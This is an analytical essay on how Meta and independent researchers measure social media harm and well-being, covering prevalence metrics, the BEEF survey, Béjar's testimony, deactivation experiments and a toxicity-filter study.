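Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) contains an examination by Ernst & Young, an outside accounting firm, of the company's controls over preparing and reporting its enforcement metrics. An examination like this can help show whether Meta followed its own procedure, but accountants don't try to judge whether views of rule-breaking posts are a valid proxy for harm.

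### New rules, new labels, new numbers

Prevalence depends on the rules as well as the feed. If 600 of every million views show threats, 900 show insults aimed at a whole group of people, and the rules forbid both, prevalence is 0.15%. If the company then allows the insults, prevalence immediately drops to 0.06%, although nobody's feed has changed. Because moderators now leave the insults up, views of them might double to 1,800 per million. People would then see more hostile posts than before the rule change, but prevalence would still be about 0.06%.

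Changing the reviewers' instructions has a similar effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in measured violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label samples, and stressed that this did not mean there was more such content. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the same main reason for increases in nudity, violence and bullying. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said it "appeared to increase" because of changes in training and review.

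These explanations are plausible, but they make the series hard to use. If better labelling raised Instagram's nudity figure by roughly half, the earlier figures were too low, and a reader can't tell which other changes are real. Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect its use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The fall in nudity on Facebook therefore came while the company was changing both how it removed nudity and how it measured it. Reviewers could separate the two effects by labelling one sample under both the old and new instructions, but Meta's summaries of these reports don't include this comparison.

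In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and cut back automated removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company presented the first results as a success, with half as many moderation mistakes and little change in prevalence in most areas. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* objects that Facebook was removing 79% less hate speech, and argues that prevalence should not have stayed flat.

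Prevalence could have stayed the same while removals fell for several reasons. Many of the posts that Facebook used to remove may have had hardly any viewers. Others may have been removed by mistake and so would never have counted towards prevalence, though mistakes alone could explain the whole fall only if at least 79% of the earlier removals had been wrong. And some posts that reviewers would have labelled as hate speech in 2024 were within the rules in 2025. Only this last explanation would mean that people saw more of what Meta used to call hate speech, and we can't rule it out from the published prevalence.

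### The BEEF survey

Instagram already used its Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) to ask users whether they had encountered various kinds of rule-breaking content or behaviour. In 2021 its researchers built a broader survey based on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a list of problems they had gathered from every channel through which users complained. Slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a lawsuit exhibit, describe the method.

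The list had 22 issues. Some came from TRIPS, including bullying, hate, nudity and unwanted sexual advances. Others did not involve breaking rules, such as feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, seeing too many adverts, or having the app crash. Each person got questions about five issues chosen at random and could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". Anyone who reported a problem then got follow-up questions about one reported issue, selected by the survey, covering where it had happened, how often, how it felt and what the person did next.

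Almost 240,000 people took part in the survey between 27 June and 8 July 2021, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that obtained the slides. Each person was asked five of the 22 questions, so each issue got about 54,000 answers on average.

| Issue, previous seven days | Group | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading content | All ages | 30.3% |
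| Witnessed hate | All ages | 25.3% |
| Unwanted sexual advances | All ages | 11.9% |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | Girls aged 13–15 | 27.4% |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | Boys aged 13–15 | 14.6% |
| Target of bullying | Girls aged 13–15 | 8.6% |
| Target of bullying | Boys aged 13–15 | 14.4% |

The 51.6% figure is the share of people who reported at least one of the five problems in their own questionnaire. It is too low as an estimate of the share who had any of the 22 problems, because nobody was asked about all of them. If the problems were unrelated to one another, the same answers would imply that about 96% of users had at least one of the 22 in a week. The real share was probably lower than 96%, because bad experiences tend to happen to the same people.

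The 51.6% figure overstates the share of people who came to harm because it includes people whose app froze. CCDH writes that 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 encountered at least one "harm", but that figure also includes frozen apps and too many adverts. The rates for single issues are much more informative.

The survey also included a holdout group of people who had not received the changes Instagram's safety and well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Instagram compared this group with people using the ordinary app, and chose a sample size large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. The changes reduced reports of disturbing violence and of trouble posting, but increased worries about privacy. The slides list no other significant differences. For most of the issues these teams were working on, six months of work seems to have changed people's reported experiences by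 about one percentage point at most.

As with any holdout, some benefits may have reached both groups, since a bully who loses his account can no longer bother people in either one. The comparison also tested safety features, so it doesn't show how many bad experiences come from ranking. Some clearly don't, since 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said it happened in private messages, which the feed doesn't rank and prevalence doesn't cover. Feeling worse about oneself is more likely to come from ranking. Of the people who reported it, 40.9% pointed to the feed or stories and 36.3% to search and the Explore page, where Instagram recommends posts from strangers.

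### Views and people as denominators

Part of the gap between 0.05% and figures such as 25% arises because prevalence is a percentage of views, while BEEF's figures are percentages of people. That part would remain even if reviewers and users agreed about every post.

Suppose 0.05% of views break the rules and everyone sees 2,000 items a week. The average person then sees one violating item a week. If exposure is even and each view is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one is

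1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A company could truthfully report that 99.95% of views were clean in a week when almost two thirds of its users saw something that broke its rules.

Exposure is probably uneven, though, because a recommender learns what each person watches and some people receive more abuse than others. The next table keeps prevalence at 0.05% and changes only who sees the violating items.

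| Who sees the violating items | People who see at least one in a week | Average number each of them sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 63% | 1.6 |
| Half go to a tenth of users | 48% | 2.1 |
| Nine tenths go to a tenth of users | 19% | 5.1 |
| All go to 5% of users | 5% | 20 |
| All go to 1% of users | 1% | 100 |

Prevalence can be the same whether the items are a mild nuisance to most people or one person in a hundred sees a great many of them. The top row may be worse if the items are crude jokes, but most people would worry far more about the bottom row if they are videos encouraging self-harm.

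Both measures are connected by a simple identity:

prevalence × items seen = share of people affected × encounters per affected person

BEEF gives rough values for the right-hand side. It found that 25.3% of respondents had witnessed hate, and CCDH reports that those who had seen hate, self-harm or unwanted advances encountered it three to four times in the week on average. Using 3.5, the average across all respondents is 0.253 × 3.5, or 0.89 encounters per person. If each person views 2,000 items a week, that is 0.044% of views, close to the 0.05% that a Meta executive announced for hate speech on Facebook in the same year.

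The match is partly luck. The 2,000 is an assumption, Facebook isn't Instagram, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as hate. The Online Hate Prevention Institute used Meta's figures to calculate a much lower rate of 791,758 views of hateful material per 100,000 Australian Instagram users a year. This is about eight per person, compared with the 46 implied by the BEEF answers. The two estimates cover different years and countries, but users probably also consider some material hateful that Meta's reviewers would allow.

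BEEF is also least accurate for the people with the most exposure. When Instagram's researchers averaged the number of encounters, they counted every answer of "10+" as 10, so a girl who saw 100 self-harm posts in a week would be counted as having seen ten.

A platform-wide percentage is least useful for measuring abuse aimed at a few people. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reports a CCDH study that found threats against American lawmakers had risen sharply after the 2025 rule changes. Meta answered that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Meta's answer doesn't contradict the finding, because Congress has 535 voting members, and abuse of them all could multiply without noticeably changing a percentage of all views on Facebook.

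Dividing by views also means that prevalence can fall even though people see just as many violating items as before. If a better recommender leads people to watch 4,000 items a week instead of 2,000, and all the extra ones are harmless, prevalence halves. Facebook's comparison with air pollution fails here because people breathe roughly the same amount of air every day, so concentration is a good guide to dose, but the amount they scroll varies enormously and the platform is trying to increase it.

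A more useful report would give the share of users who saw zero, one, or more than ten violating items in a week. Meta's current method can't produce this because a sample of single views rarely includes the same person twice. Meta would have to sample people and label everything each of them saw, or 2,000 items per person in the example. Human reviewers could do that only for a small sample, but the AI tools Meta is adding to its measurements might make a larger one practical.

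### Béjar's argument and Meta's reply

Béjar ran Facebook's safety and user-support engineering from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly received sexual advances and harassment on the app. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg about a "critical gap" between the company's approach to harm and users' experience of it. The email was later released as *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Béjar, 2023).

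Bejar gave his reasons to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He said that during his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. About 90% of the people who had posted something that another user reported said they hadn't meant to upset anyone. If he is right, most of the distress would remain even if the rules were enforced better and the measured prevalence of rule-breaking posts was very low.

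Béjar also thinks that user reports give a false picture. He told Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience each week, that 1% of them reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. That is about one user in every 10,000. The 51% appears to be the BEEF total, which includes crashes and adverts. Few people would report those as offensive content, so the figures are less damning than they seem. But that explanation doesn't apply to private sexual messages, and Béjar testified that in September 2023 he still could find no way for a minor to flag a conversation as an unwanted advance.

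Béjar's main argument is that Meta sets goals by metrics, so staff work on whatever has a metric, and for the company "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". In notes on internal documents that he gave the Senate, Béjar (2023) writes that his team got more resources for BEEF but that Instagram did not adopt all the team's recommendations for regular measurement, reporting and goals. He made the same argument to a jury in August 2026, in one of several lawsuits that have used his evidence. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* that he testified that pay and performance reviews for people building the apps depended mostly on user numbers and time spent.

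As a remedy, he proposes continuously surveying teenagers and publishing the results every quarter, broken down by age and part of the app. He would also ask whether people got help. Before 2015, his team rewrote the steps for reporting bullying to use teenagers' own language, and the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed them rose from 11% to 82%. He writes that by the end, the best single measure of such a tool was the question "Did you get help with what you needed?"

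*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as calling it "absurd" to suggest that the company had only begun such surveys in 2019 or that they conflicted with measuring prevalence. He said Meta acted on both. The article also reports Béjar's view that managers who had built careers on small improvements in prevalence did not want to hear that the approach wasn't working.

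Stone is right that the measures don't conflict, as the arithmetic shows. Prevalence also lets Meta do things a survey can't, such as check whether moderators are keeping up with a wave of violent videos and trace each labelled view to a post that someone can remove. A respondent who says she saw something hateful last week usually can't say which post it was. But Béjar's complaint is about what Meta publishes and rewards, so acting on both measures in private doesn't answer it. The company releases prevalence figures as its public measure of safety, while the BEEF results reached the public through a whistleblower and a court case.

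### Weak points of the survey

Meta's lawyers challenged BEEF's credibility when Béjar testified in New Mexico, according to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*. BEEF does have weaknesses.

The questions are broad. "Bullying" covers threats and damage to someone's reputation, but also insults, disrespect and being left out. A boy whose friends didn't tag him in a photo and a boy who got a death threat can both answer yes. The misinformation question covers anything "false or misleading", so someone who thinks accurate vaccine reports are lies would count them. Such answers are good evidence of how people feel about what they see, but not of how much false content there is.

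People also misremember dates. They may report an upsetting event from three weeks ago as happening in "the last 7 days", an error survey researchers call telescoping, which would raise the figures. Forgetting would lower them, especially for minor things that people scrolled past. These errors matter less in the holdout comparison, because both groups answered the same questions and presumably forgot at the same rate.

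Non-response is harder to judge. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey, and anyone who reported a problem was asked their age last, so every figure for teenagers leaves out the people who quit before reaching that question. Judging from the slides, people with no problem to report seem to have been asked their age right after their five issues, while the others got follow-up questions first. If so, people with bad experiences had more chances to drop out before giving their age, which would make the rates for teenagers too low. But people who are angry with Instagram may have been more likely to start the survey, which would push the rates up.

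The results also changed a good deal during analysis. Béjar wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in a single week, but the research team later revised this to 13%. He gave a figure of 39.4% for negative comparison in that age group, compared with 27.4% for girls and 14.6% for boys in the slides. Even 13% is about one young teenager in eight every week, which would still not be rare after any plausible correction for telescoping. But outsiders need to see how the company calculated this headline figure, since it nearly halved between drafts.

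BEEF also covered only bad experiences, so it can't show what people would lose by leaving Instagram. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, American teenagers said they largely use TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat for fun and connection, which the same teenager could truthfully say while also reporting bad experiences.

### The Neely Social Media Index

If Meta made BEEF a target, its staff could improve the score by softening a question or by losing the unhappiest users. A survey run by someone else, with fixed wording and the same questions for every platform, is harder to adjust. The University of Southern California's Neely Center has run one since 2023, using a nationally representative panel of American adults. The first wave, described in the center's *Social Media Index* (2023), had 1,965 respondents.

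For each service they use, respondents say whether in the past 28 days they had an experience that affected them negatively, saw content they consider bad for the world, felt a meaningful connection with others, or learned something useful or important. *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* (Motyl, 2025) reports the results up to January 2025. X had the largest share of users who had seen content they considered bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. These two services also had the largest shares of users reporting negative personal experiences, and Pinterest had the smallest. YouTube had the largest share who had learned something useful or important, at 50.9%, in a statistical tie with Reddit.

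WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messages were the only services on which most users had felt a meaningful connection. None of them depends on a ranked feed. This suggests that counting comments under public posts was an odd way for Facebook to measure closeness, but it doesn't prove that feeds weaken friendships, because people use these services mainly with friends and relatives they already have. On Instagram, the share of users reporting a meaningful connection rose by 4.5 percentage points over the two years. Negative experiences also rose, but by less than the margin of error.

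Small samples make the trends uncertain. About 15.5% of American adults use Reddit, so a sample of 1,965 includes about 300 Reddit users. A result of 30% among them has a margin of error of about five percentage points. After the first year, *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reported fewer negative experiences on Nextdoor, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. By January 2025, only Nextdoor's decline was statistically significant, and Facebook's figure had returned to roughly its starting level.

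The index is also a useful check on BEEF, in which 30.3% of Instagram users reported seeing false or misleading content in one week. A longer period should give a higher figure, but in the index at most 25% of Instagram's adult users in America reported seeing content that was bad for the world in four weeks, since Facebook ranked second at 25%. The index's question gave misleading and hateful content as examples. If people saw an average of one violating item a week and exposure were even, the share who saw at least one would rise from 63% in one week to 98% in four. A share of 5% would stay at 5% only if the same users saw all the violating items every week.

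Some of the contrast arises because BEEF, unlike Neely, included teenagers, and its youngest groups reported the most problems. Wording probably explains much more, since people may notice a misleading post without thinking it bad for the world. Both surveys leave that judgement to respondents. Neither shows how much of the problem ranking causes, because X may attract people who look for political fights. To find out, researchers have to change the feed and then survey users, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did, with questions from the index among its outcome measures.

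## Measuring well-being: screen time, mood surveys and deactivation experiments

Bad experiences are only part of how a platform affects well-being. The easiest proxy for the overall effect is time spent on it, which phones log automatically and parents understand. The reasoning is that if social media is bad for people, more of it should be worse.

### Remembered minutes and logged minutes

Most research on screen time has relied on asking people how much they use their devices. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both self-reports and logs of device use. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Overestimates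 and underestimates were equally common, so no single correction would fix the self-reports.

People who choose the same broad survey answer can differ widely in how much they use social media. *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues, 2026) compared 103 people's answers with their TikTok data files. People who reported more use tended to receive more videos, with a correlation of 0.55. But among those who said they had used TikTok "sometimes" in the past month, one had received 99 videos and another 19,526.

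If these errors were random, they would make real links look weaker. For example, if logged time had a correlation of 0.20 with depression, self-reported time would have a correlation of only 0.20 × 0.38, or about 0.08. But the errors may depend on mood. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which people with more depressive symptoms estimated their use less accurately. Errors of that kind can create a false link or hide a real one.

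Whether a study measures screen time with phone logs or self-reports can change its result. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the two in 495 adolescents. It found that both measures were weakly related to externalizing symptoms, such as aggression and rule-breaking, but only the teenagers' reports about the past year were related to internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood.

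The gap is wider for questionnaires on "problematic" use. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025) found a correlation of 0.48 between depression symptoms and scores on one such questionnaire, compared with 0.15 for the number of Instagram notifications, taken from phone data. Part of the higher correlation probably comes from the questions themselves, since they ask about things like failed attempts to cut down, and depressed people may judge themselves harshly when answering.

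Even perfectly accurate screen-time logs would have a problem of content validity, because they record how long people use an app but not what they do on it. An hour spent messaging a sister on Instagram would look the same in the log as an hour spent watching diet videos.

### Daily limits that few people kept

If time spent on social media harms well-being, reducing that time should improve it. In an influential 2018 study, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked University of Pennsylvania students to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each per day. Loneliness fell, as did depression among students who had started with high levels of it, but most other measures showed no difference.

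Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her students tried to repeat this in four experiments reported in 2026. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes the results. The first three experiments had 644 participants under 30, all with iPhones, who sent in screenshots of their logged use. The researchers randomly assigned some to carry on as usual and others to cut down for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Well-being did not improve meaningfully.

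Participants had started at nearly three hours a day. Of the 346 people with a 30-minute limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under it in at least one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the team raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. Again, the groups did not differ on any measure of well-being.

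These experiments provide good evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down, but little about the effect of actually cutting down. If only the tenth of participants who kept to the limit for a week benefited, and they improved by 0.20 SD, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.02 SD, which is too small to detect with a few hundred participants.

Other trials have had more encouraging results. In one, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, a one-hour limit made young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety less lonely. Researchers also disagree about how to combine the trials' results. A 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found no statistically significant effect of social media on mental health. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*,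 reanalysed it because it had ignored how long people stayed off social media, and reached the opposite conclusion.

### What well-being scales ask

"Well-being" can mean a judgement about one's life, a passing mood or the absence of illness, and researchers have a different questionnaire for each.

| Measure | What people answer | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How far they agree with statements such as "I was satisfied with my life" | Past four weeks |
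| Recalled emotion | How much of the time they felt happy, depressed or anxious | Past four weeks |
| Momentary mood | How happy they feel on a scale from 1 to 10, in reply to a text message | Right now |
| PHQ-8 | How often they had each of eight symptoms of depression, such as trouble sleeping | Past two weeks |
| GAD-7 | How often they had each of seven symptoms of anxiety, such as trouble relaxing | Past two weeks |

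The periods shown for the first two come from experiments on leaving Facebook. The PHQ-8 and GAD-7 are clinical screening tools. They are better than a life-satisfaction scale at identifying people who may need treatment, but they can't show much improvement in someone who started with almost no symptoms.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and measured the effects in several ways. Compared with people who stayed, those who left reported higher life satisfaction (by 0.12 SD), less anxiety (0.10), less depression (0.09) and more happiness (0.08). But in their replies to daily text messages, the improvements in mood and loneliness ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none was statistically significant.

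A researcher who had used only the text messages would have reported no detectable benefit. Momentary mood may still have improved, because an effect of 0.06 SD on it would be nearly as large as the effect on recalled happiness. But the two kinds of question measure different things. Someone may feel much the same at a given moment and still be more satisfied with a month in which she took up the piano again.

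A third measure is the payment users would require to give up Facebook. Before the experiment, the median for four weeks was $100 and the mean was $180. Economists often use such prices to measure how much a service benefits people, and by that measure Facebook benefited its users greatly. Yet after four weeks away, about 80% of those who had left agreed that leaving had been good for them. The price they wanted for another four weeks fell, but by 14% at most. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the surveys or the prices are the better guide to welfare.

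### Paying people to leave

Payment worked much better than reminders. In the 2018 experiment, more than 90% of the people paid to leave complied. Two larger experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran them with researchers at Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text of the resulting paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025).

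| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Time off the platform | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Comparison group | Stayed on | Left for the first week only | Left for the first week only |
| Payment for leaving | $102 | $150 | $150 |
| Improvement in overall index | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |

The 2020 index combined three questions about how much of the time people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The average effect across both platforms was about as large as if 4 in every 100 people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A meta-analysis of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy found an average improvement of 0.27 SD. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% of that amount, and from leaving Instagram about 15%.

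The evidence for Facebook is stronger than for Instagram. If there were no effect, a result at least as large as the Instagram one, considered on its own, would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But it was one of 61 outcomes in a study that was mainly about politics, and after a correction for testing so many, it no longer met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

Experiments also avoid a serious error in surveys that correlate platform use with well-being. Unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook because they are unhappy, so the correlation can overstate the harm Facebook causes. In the 2018 data, the correlation between Facebook use and well-being implied an effect of about 0.23 SD, well over twice what the experiment found. The same experiment gave little support to the idea behind Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions score, that the platform is better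 for people who use it actively.

Both studies left out the people most attached to the platforms. The 2018 study's main analysis covered only the 61% of participants who were willing to leave for less than $102. The 2020 study accepted only people who would leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those who saw an invitation completed it. Weighting can correct for age or party, but probably not for how much someone would miss their friends' news, so the average user may gain less from leaving than these participants did. Because everyone else stayed on the platform, the results also don't show what would happen if a whole group of friends left together.

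### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, called "Project Mercury". In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing social media companies filed a brief quoting internal documents about it. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. The brief alleges that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. According to Carrier Management, a trade publication, one staff researcher nevertheless wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

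Meta says the study was spoiled by expectation effects, which are changes caused by what people believe about a treatment rather than by the treatment itself. Drug trials deal with these effects by giving some patients a placebo, but people who leave Facebook know they have left. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, as saying that Mercury was a pilot "intentionally designed to overcome expectation effects" and that it ended because it failed to do so. He said it found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better after stopping.

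The objection is reasonable and, as Stone pointed out, also applies to the academic experiments. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel virtuous after a week away and rate their well-being higher. This could also explain why recalled well-being improved more clearly than momentary mood in 2018.

But the pattern Stone described could appear even if expectations had no effect. A woman whom Facebook upsets every evening will probably come to believe that it is bad for her, and she will also feel better when she stops using it. To find out whether expectations contributed to the improvement, Meta would have had to change them separately, for example by telling a random half of participants that a break usually helps and the other half that it usually doesn't.

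The 2020 election study partly addressed the problem by having its comparison group leave for a week as well, so that everyone saw themselves as part of a deactivation study. But people who were still off the platform in the sixth week knew it, and Allcott and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that this influenced the answers. Lawyers for one side chose the passages about Mercury that became public, and those in the press reports give no sample size or effect size. That makes it hard to weigh Mercury against the published studies.

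The filing also raises the question of who chooses the measure. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, interprets further court documents, released in October 2026, as evidence that Meta planned to use study design to steer research on young people's mental health. The 2018 results show that choosing between a monthly questionnaire and a text message can change a study's headline result even if no one falsifies data.

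### Everything else that goes when a platform goes

Even a deactivation study free of expectation effects would not measure what a recommender does. People who leave Facebook lose its ranked feed, but also their groups, event invitations, adverts and family photos. They also do something else with the time. In simplified form:

effect of leaving = effect of losing the ranking + effect of losing everything else + effect of what replaces it

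Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform's ranking lowers a user's well-being by 0.08 SD compared with a plain chronological feed, contact with friends on the platform raises it by 0.05 SD, and the app she would use instead lowers it by 0.02 SD. Leaving would then improve her well-being by only 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.01 SD, and a deactivation experiment would miss the harm from the ranking. With other numbers, leaving could help a lot even if the ranking were harmless.

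The results of a deactivation experiment depend on what people do with the time they get back. The 2020 study tracked app use on some participants' phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of its app by 37 minutes a day, and about three quarters of that time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of other services, several of which have their own recommenders. In the 2018 study, by contrast, participants reported spending less time on other social media and more time with friends and family or watching television alone, although that finding relies on their memory.

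Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. This is larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. Facebook had no news feed when it reached the colleges, so feed ranking can't have caused the decline.

### A feed without toxic posts

Researchers can only find out what the feed contributes by leaving people on the platform and changing what they see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues did this in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), using a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. Perspective, an automatic classifier, estimated the share of people who would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above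 0.33 for a random 60% of participants. Half of the rest saw everything, and the other half had a similar amount of content hidden at random, to check whether hiding posts was itself disruptive.

The filter reduced toxic items to 0.05% of what the treated group saw, compared with 7.75% in the comparison groups. After six weeks, the treated group unexpectedly felt worse.

| Outcome | Change due to the filter |
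|---|---|
| Combined anxiety and depression symptoms | +0.15 SD |
| Anxiety score (GAD-7, 0–21) | +0.7 points |
| Depression score (PHQ-8, rescaled to 0–27) | +1.0 points |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD |

Random hiding had no such effect, so the damage seems to come from losing the toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that people lost touch with what those around them were arguing about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was 0.17 SD for those who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mostly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mostly used Reddit, where feeds are built around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning came from the user's own side. People may also have lost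 a chance to compare themselves favourably with others, since the treated group became less inclined to think they had more good qualities than other people.

This design addresses Meta's objection to deactivation studies better than any of those studies could. The recruitment adverts didn't mention toxicity, removed posts left no gap in the feed, and treated users were no more likely than others to report that their feeds had changed. Anyone who guessed the purpose would presumably have expected to feel better.

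The size of the effect is harder to trust. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 remained in the main analysis, although dropping out was unrelated to group assignment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. With this much imprecision, an estimate must be at least 0.1 SD to reach the usual threshold for significance, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would be at least double the true effect. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave had completed its main survey, so the loneliness explanation rests on less data. They also recruited people who, unlike most, use social media mainly on a computer.

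The direction of the effect is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a quality score as a proxy for well-being. A platform that judged this filter by the toxicity of its feed would have considered it a near-perfect success, even though users' symptoms rose during those six weeks. Toxic posts may still be harmful, because the experiment measured only readers, and the people the posts insult, as well as society, may be far better off without them.

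Deactivation and filtering had opposite effects, but both results can be true. Leaving Facebook removes the arguments, the holiday photos, the adverts and an hour of scrolling. Removing them all may improve well-being even if removing the arguments alone does not.

### Hidden likes

Instagram tested a smaller change, to the interface instead of the feed. It hid the number of likes on posts, on the theory that people feel worse when they see how popular others are. Negative comparison fell by 2%, but well-being did not change.

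In the BEEF survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. A relative fall of 2% would lower that share to about 26.9%, or roughly one girl fewer in every 180. The effect is real but very small, perhaps because people compare themselves with a beautiful holiday photo whether or not there is a number under it.

Hiding likes reduced comparison so little that the null result for well-being is unsurprising. Suppose that ending all negative comparison on Instagram would raise well-being by 0.30 SD, which is more than the average psychological treatment achieves. If the benefit were proportional, cutting comparison by 2% would raise well-being by 0.006 SD, and almost no survey could detect that. The test therefore suggests that hiding likes does little to reduce comparison, but it gives no reason to think that comparison is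 harmless.

The narrower measure was also more informative. A question about comparison is related closely enough to the change to detect its effect, while a question about life in general may be too broad, as in Facebook's 2018 survey of its new ranking. But a narrow measure can miss side effects. If a team had asked users of the toxicity filter only whether they saw fewer insults, it would not have learned about the anxiety.

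### Averages and the people they hide

The average improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.041 SD. That could mean everyone felt very slightly better, or that 5% of people improved by 0.82 SD, three times the benefit of a typical psychological treatment, while nobody else changed. A company might reasonably ignore the first result but not the second.

Researchers usually look for vulnerable groups by splitting the sample. In the 2020 study, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD after leaving Instagram, and the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. This is tentative support for a common worry about Instagram and young women. The split was unplanned and one of several tried, and a test of whether the four groups differed at all gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. On Facebook, by contrast, people over 35 benefited most.

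Results split by mental health have been no more consistent. In the 2018 study, people who were already unhappy gained more from leaving Facebook, but the difference was not significant in the much larger 2020 study. The toxicity filter had an estimated effect of 0.05 SD on the quarter of participants with the fewest symptoms at the start and 0.22 SD on the quarter with the most. With about 166 people in each quarter, chance could easily have produced this gap.

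Individual results vary even more. In Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health*, John Torous, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, says of its participants that "the variance was just so tremendous". Some of that variance would have appeared without the detox, because people's moods change from week to week anyway. An experiment can show that one group gained more than another, but it can't show how much a particular person gained from leaving, because the same person can't both leave and stay in the same month.

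A platform can learn more than a single average would show if it names the groups it is worried about before the experiment starts and recruits enough people from each to measure the effect on them. It can also report how many people cross a clinical threshold, as the toxicity study did.

All three deactivation experiments recruited only adults, so they excluded the group people worry about most, teenagers such as the 15-year-old with the diet videos.

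### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have risked fines of up to A$54.6 million if they fail to stop people under 16 from having accounts, according to *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026). The Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate the ban's effects. Before the ban began, Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, said the evaluation would look at whether young people sleep more, see each other more, read, play sport, take fewer antidepressants and do better in school tests.

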